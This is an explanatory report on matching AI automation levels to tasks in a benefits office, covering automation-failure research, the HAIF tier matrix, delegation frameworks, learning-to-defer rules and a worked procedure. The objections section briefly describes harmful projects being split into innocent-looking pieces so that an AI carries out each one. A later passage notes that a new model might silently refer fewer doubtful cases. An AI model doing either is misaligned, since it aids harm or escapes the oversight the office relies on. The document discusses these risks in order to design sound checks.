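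To pick a level of automation for each function, the designer first considers whether it would change people's workload, make them less aware of what is happening, make them complacent or erode their skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. If a level does badly on any of these criteria, the designer tries another. The amount of judgement the task requires is not one of the criteria.

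A level describes how much of the work the machine does, not how much judgement the task requires. A clerk with a pencil does Task A at level 1, and a program that calculates and pays without telling anyone does it at level 10, but the rules leave both equally little choice. An office therefore can't convert a judgement score directly into a level. The score is more useful for finding which function contains the open choice. That function is often choosing an action, but in Robodebt it was analysis, where the choice was whether to average people's incomes.

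### What happens when automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it worked at a higher level or performed a later function, so recommending an action counted as more automation than analysing information. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are opposite.

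More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). When the system broke down and people had to take over, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). More automation also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

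The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. Tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though at most four of the six experiments had data on breakdowns. If this pattern holds in offices, giving an officer a recommendation is a bigger step than giving her a better summary. The Anthropic trial fits this, since analysts mostly adopted the options their agent favoured.

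The experiments on breakdowns may understate the danger in an office, where a failing AI system usually keeps running and produces wrong recommendations that look right. An officer knows she has to take over when the screen goes blank, but not when the system has misread a date.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels can predict much about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They also cite an American aviation report on airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies. Pilots can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other systems in many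 combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale, so several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination.

The two critics then tested for the trade-off with professional operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), and did not find it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software guiding the operators kept working, so nobody had to work without it. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. The operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the theory predicts. But Wickens and colleagues accept that their own meta-analysis lacked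 professionals in realistic settings, and that the question is still open for real workplaces.

An office can therefore use the levels to describe an arrangement, but should run a trial to see how its officers perform under it.

### The HAIF matrix

Several schemes from 2026 try to connect the features of a task to how much an AI agent may do. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes one for teams that plan their work in short cycles, as many software developers do. The team rates four things:

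- structuredness, or how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are
- verifiability
- the consequence of an error
- the capability that AI has already demonstrated on this type of task

A matrix maps the ratings to one of four tiers. At Tier 1, AI assists a person. At Tier 2, it produces work that a person reviews in full. At Tier 3, people check only a sample of its work. At Tier 4, it works independently within set limits, with periodic audits.

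| Structuredness | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
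| Low on either | Low on either | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

The matrix accounts for judgement mainly through structuredness. A task with low structuredness stays at Tier 1 or below even if AI has done it flawlessly for years, so the matrix relies on premise 2. Tier 1 needs no separate check because a person is doing the work, so this rule relies on premise 4. The analysts in the Anthropic trial would have been at Tier 1.

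Bara recognises that the scheme does not fully cover long conversations between a person and an AI system. For these, he suggests the person stop every 25 to 30 minutes and explain, without AI, what they have decided and why. That may not be enough, because the person may repeat the AI system's arguments, as most analysts did in the trial.

For Task A, the result depends on how the office rates the consequence of a wrong payment. If it rates the consequence medium, a mature system reaches Tier 3. Bara recommends checking 20% of the work at first, which would take about 100 hours a year at three minutes a payment. If the office rates the consequence high because the harm is financial, the system can't go beyond Tier 2, and checking every payment would take 500 hours a year.

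The matrix's rule for advancing AI is also circular for tasks where an error would have serious consequences. AI can advance only by building up a record at a lower tier, but an office may not use unproven AI on these tasks at all, so the AI cannot build one. The office could solve this by testing the system on closed files, where its mistakes affect nobody.

The recommended minimum before promotion is three work cycles to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and eight more to reach Tier 4, which totals 32 weeks with two-week cycles. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without approval. When managers are under pressure to automate, it makes sense that only the decision to give AI more work has to wait for evidence.

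No team has yet tested the scheme in practice. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates and expects teams to circumvent the rules where managers reward speed over accuracy. In his own example of an imagined software project, two of the six items, a documentation update and a script for moving live data, get a higher tier than the closest row of the matrix would allow.

### Two other schemes from 2026

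Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about judgement. A task is a good candidate for an AI agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can specify the steps or their order in advance.
- The work involves ambiguous or unstructured material.
- It requires action across several systems.
- The agent or a supervisor can tell whether the work is going well.
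- The team can limit the harm.
- The agent would beat a simpler alternative by a margin that the team states beforehand.

The first two criteria favour tasks that demand a lot of judgement, which HAIF restricts. The schemes conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues ask whether a team needs an agent at all, when a fixed program might be enough, while HAIF covers how closely to supervise whatever the team uses. Task A would rightly fail the first two criteria, since a conventional program can do the arithmetic more cheaply than an agent. An office that simply gave its low-scoring tasks to AI agents would be using agents for the tasks that least need them.

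Some conditions rule out delegating a task to an agent, no matter how many criteria the task meets. These include outcomes that nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. Task C may be ruled out because its outcome is so hard to verify, but an agent could still do any parts whose results someone can check.

An agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, for example, meets all six criteria, provided it reduces delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent that reviews code meets only two, so the team should use a simpler AI tool. If an agent passes, the team sorts its possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. The hospital agent may read a chart on its own and draft discharge instructions for approval, but may never sign the discharge order. Sorting actions this way is more precise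 than setting one level for the whole task. The researchers developed the scheme with advice from two senior practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics but give no matrix or pass mark. The characteristics that bear on judgement are subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference), uncertainty and verifiability. Highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback. If a task is too subjective or too costly to verify, the system should keep splitting it until each part can be checked.

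Splitting a task works well when it is hard to check because it is large, but less well when it has an unsettled payoff. The office can divide Task C into counting missed deadlines, estimating the effect of the messages and adding up their cost, all of which someone can check. It must still judge whether the effect was worth the cost, and further splitting won't turn that into a matter of fact. The framework allows for this by assigning some parts to people. Like the other two schemes, it is a proposal that still needs testing on real delegation decisions.

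### Deciding case by case

Giving the whole task one level means handling the claimant with a complete hospital letter the same way as the one whose notice may never have arrived. The alternative in machine learning is to decide for each case whether AI or a person should handle it. The oldest method passes a case to a person whenever the software's confidence is below a threshold. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, which also accounts for how well the person is likely to do.

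For a case x, the rule is to defer if

Lₐ(x) > Lₕ(x) + t

Here Lₐ(x) is the expected loss if the AI system decides the case, Lₕ(x) is the expected loss if a person decides it, and t is the cost of the person's time.

Suppose an AI system is deciding whether to accept a late claim. In this invented example, wrongly refusing a claimant who had good cause for being late costs €1,000, and wrongly accepting one who didn't costs €100. The system estimates from the file that the probability of good cause is q. The expected loss is €100(1 − q) from accepting and €1,000q from refusing. If no officer is involved, the system should accept whenever q is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

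Suppose an officer spends 40 minutes on a file, which costs €20, and her decisions have an expected loss of €20. The system should defer to her when the expected loss of its better option is more than €40, which happens when q is between 4% and 60%.

| File | q | AI's better option | Expected loss with AI | Expected loss and time with officer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital letter covers the whole period | 98% | Accept | €2 | €40 | AI |
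| Notice may not have arrived | 50% | Accept | €50 | €40 | Officer |
| Excuse contradicts the office's records | 5% | Refuse | €50 | €40 | Officer |
| Claimant gives no reason at all | 1% | Refuse | €10 | €40 | AI |

An officer should see the third file even though the system's confidence is 95%, because a wrong refusal is so costly. On the second file, if the officer can't find out more about the missing notice, her expected loss is also €50. Deferring would then cost €70, so the AI system should accept the claim even though it can't determine whether the excuse is true. A doubtful case should therefore go to a person only if they are likely to do better, by enough to justify the time.

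The results depend on the two costs, which the office has to choose before it can use learning to defer. If it considers a wrong acceptance five times as bad, at €500, the upper limit for deferral rises from 60% to 92%, and many more claims go to officers. Learning to defer also assumes that each case has a right answer. On an underdetermined file, q can only represent something like the share of officers who would accept, and deferring sends the file to someone who has the authority to choose but is no more likely to be correct.

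Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) got encouraging results in medicine with CoDoC, their system for learning from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to defer to clinicians. In a test on old British breast-screening records, which did not affect anyone's care, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process of two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

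A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a related approach on about 106,000 women. AI sent scans with a high estimated risk to two radiologists and most others to one. In results published in 2025, this approach detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. A radiologist still read every scan. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from matching the number of readers to the risk.

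People may also behave differently when they know that an AI system has passed them a case. In a 2022 study using wildlife photographs, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found that people did better on deferred cases when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. This suggests sending the benefits officer the claim and the documents without the system's tentative answer.

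Deferral fails if the system is confidently wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident. The office can check for overconfidence by comparing q with results on closed files. Of the claims that the system rates at 98%, about 98 in 100 should turn out to have good cause. But a fault in the rule itself may not show up as doubt about any case. Robodebt's software could have calculated every debt with complete confidence, so an office that defers single cases still needs someone to examine the method for the whole task.

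### A worked procedure for Tasks A, B and C

The benefits office can combine these ideas in one procedure. The scores and levels below are invented.

**Each task should be split into decisions.** Task A involves deciding which receipts count as income and doing the arithmetic. In Task B, an officer establishes what happened and then decides whether it amounts to good cause. In Task C, an analyst chooses a measure of success, estimates the effect and considers whether it was worth the cost. Experienced staff should correct the list of decisions.

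Three raters separately score each decision on the five levels of the guidelines factor from the federal job-evaluation scheme. They score it under the current rules and ignore what AI can do. The office takes the middle score and asks for written reasons if any two raters are more than one level apart.

Disagreement should be audited on a sample. In the earlier noise audit of 40 late claims, the five officers still disagreed on four files. For Task A, two clerks calculate the same 50 payments, and any difference shows a mistake or a gap in the rules on income. Task C has only one pilot, so two analysts each write down which measure they would use before seeing any results.

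Before delegating a task, the office can trial the AI system on closed files. Graders then check the system's decisions and the officers' for clear errors, without knowing which are which. If the system makes no errors in n cases, the office can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 3/n. For an error-free trial of 3,000 payments, which a second program can check, that limit is 0.1%. For an error-free trial of 100 late claims, the limit is 3%, which could mean up to 15 errors a year among 500 claims. For Task C, the office can test the system's estimates on past evaluations, but no trial will show whether its recommendation was right.

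The office sets a level for each decision based on the score, the trial, the harm an error would do and who has the authority to decide.

| Decision | Scores | Arrangement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: which receipts count | 2, 2, 3 | AI proposes a category, and a clerk approves unusual ones | 5 for unusual receipts, 7 for the rest |
| A: the arithmetic | 1, 1, 1 | A program calculates and pays, and a second program recalculates | 7 |
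| B: what happened | 2, 2, 3 | AI draws up a timeline with links to the documents | 4 |
| B: whether it is good cause | 3, 3, 4 | AI accepts plain claims, and an officer decides the rest without seeing a recommendation | 7 for plain claims, 1 for the rest |
| C: the measure of success | 4, 4, 5 | The analyst chooses first, then AI lists alternatives | 2 |
| C: the effect of the messages | 2, 2, 3 | AI runs the analysis with each defensible measure, and the analyst checks it | 5 |
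| C: whether it was worth the cost | 4, 5, 5 | Managers decide from the analyst's reasons | 1 |

The score alone determines very little about how to delegate a task. Establishing what happened in Task B and estimating the effect in Task C score the same as sorting receipts, but all three are delegated differently because different checks are available for each. High scores mainly show where someone has to choose a value or a policy before AI can apply it.

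**Review schedule.** The office reviews the arrangement after six months, or sooner if the regulation, the AI model or the mix of claimants changes. Between reviews, an officer checks a random sample of accepted claims. Officers also decide some plain claims themselves. Tomašev et al. and Bara both recommend keeping some work like this for people, because those who see only the hardest cases can lose the skills needed to judge them.

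If the AI system accepts 300 of the 500 late claims a year, the officers' work on them falls from about 333 hours to 133, a saving of 200. But in the first year, auditing 200 decisions at 40 minutes each takes about 133 hours and grading 100 trial files takes another 67, so the office saves no time on Task B. Offices that apply the same regulation could share an audit. An office with only 50 late claims a year would do better to keep an officer on them and use AI for the timeline.

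### Objections to the procedure

**Raters with a stake in automation may skew their scores.** A manager with a savings target may score a decision about "good cause" too low by treating it as picking from a list, while an officer who fears for her job may score it too high. Taking the median of three scores protects against one biased rater, but not against three who report to the same manager. The panel should therefore include someone with a different interest, such as an adviser who represents claimants.

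The audit can also reveal scores that are too low. If raters put a decision at level 1 but officers still disagree about it after correcting their mistakes, the raters have missed a choice. The audit won't catch every such score, because officers who share a habit may agree on an open question. Biased raters also have less to gain from a low score if the AI system must still do well on closed files before the decision is delegated.

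**Managers will split tasks until every part passes.** Suppose the office delegates only decisions that score below 3. A manager could replace the question of good cause with three others: whether the claimant sent a document, whether it names an illness, and whether the dates cover the deadline. Each question scores 1. The system accepts a claim if all three answers are yes and refuses it otherwise. A claimant whose records burned in a fire would therefore lose her appeal, even though the regulation lists that excuse.

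Choosing the three questions now takes the judgement, and nobody has scored that choice. To prevent this, raters should score the whole task as well as its parts. If the whole gets a 3 and no part gets more than 1, the office should ask who decided that the parts were enough, and score that decision too. It should also run the new version on the files that officers disagreed about. Tomašev and colleagues describe a more serious form of the problem, in which someone divides a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, so an AI system that would refuse the whole project carries out every piece.

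Splitting can still be legitimate. A clear rule that the office adopts openly, after considering whom it would exclude, may be fairer than leaving every officer to interpret two vague words.

**Scores that include AI's abilities will go out of date as AI improves.** This affects the exposure and delegability indices. HAIF partly avoids the problem by rating demonstrated capability separately, but its tier still depends on that rating and has to change when capability does. If the supplier replaces the model during the 32-week wait for promotion, much of the record will belong to a system the office no longer uses.

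The office should record the judgement score and the trial result separately. It can date the score by the version of the regulation and the result by the version of the model. When a new model arrives, the office repeats the trial on the same closed files and keeps the score unchanged. Arora and colleagues add that such a test should cover the limits of the system's authority as well as its accuracy. A new model might decide plain claims better than the old one but refer fewer doubtful ones, and a test of plain claims alone would not reveal the change.
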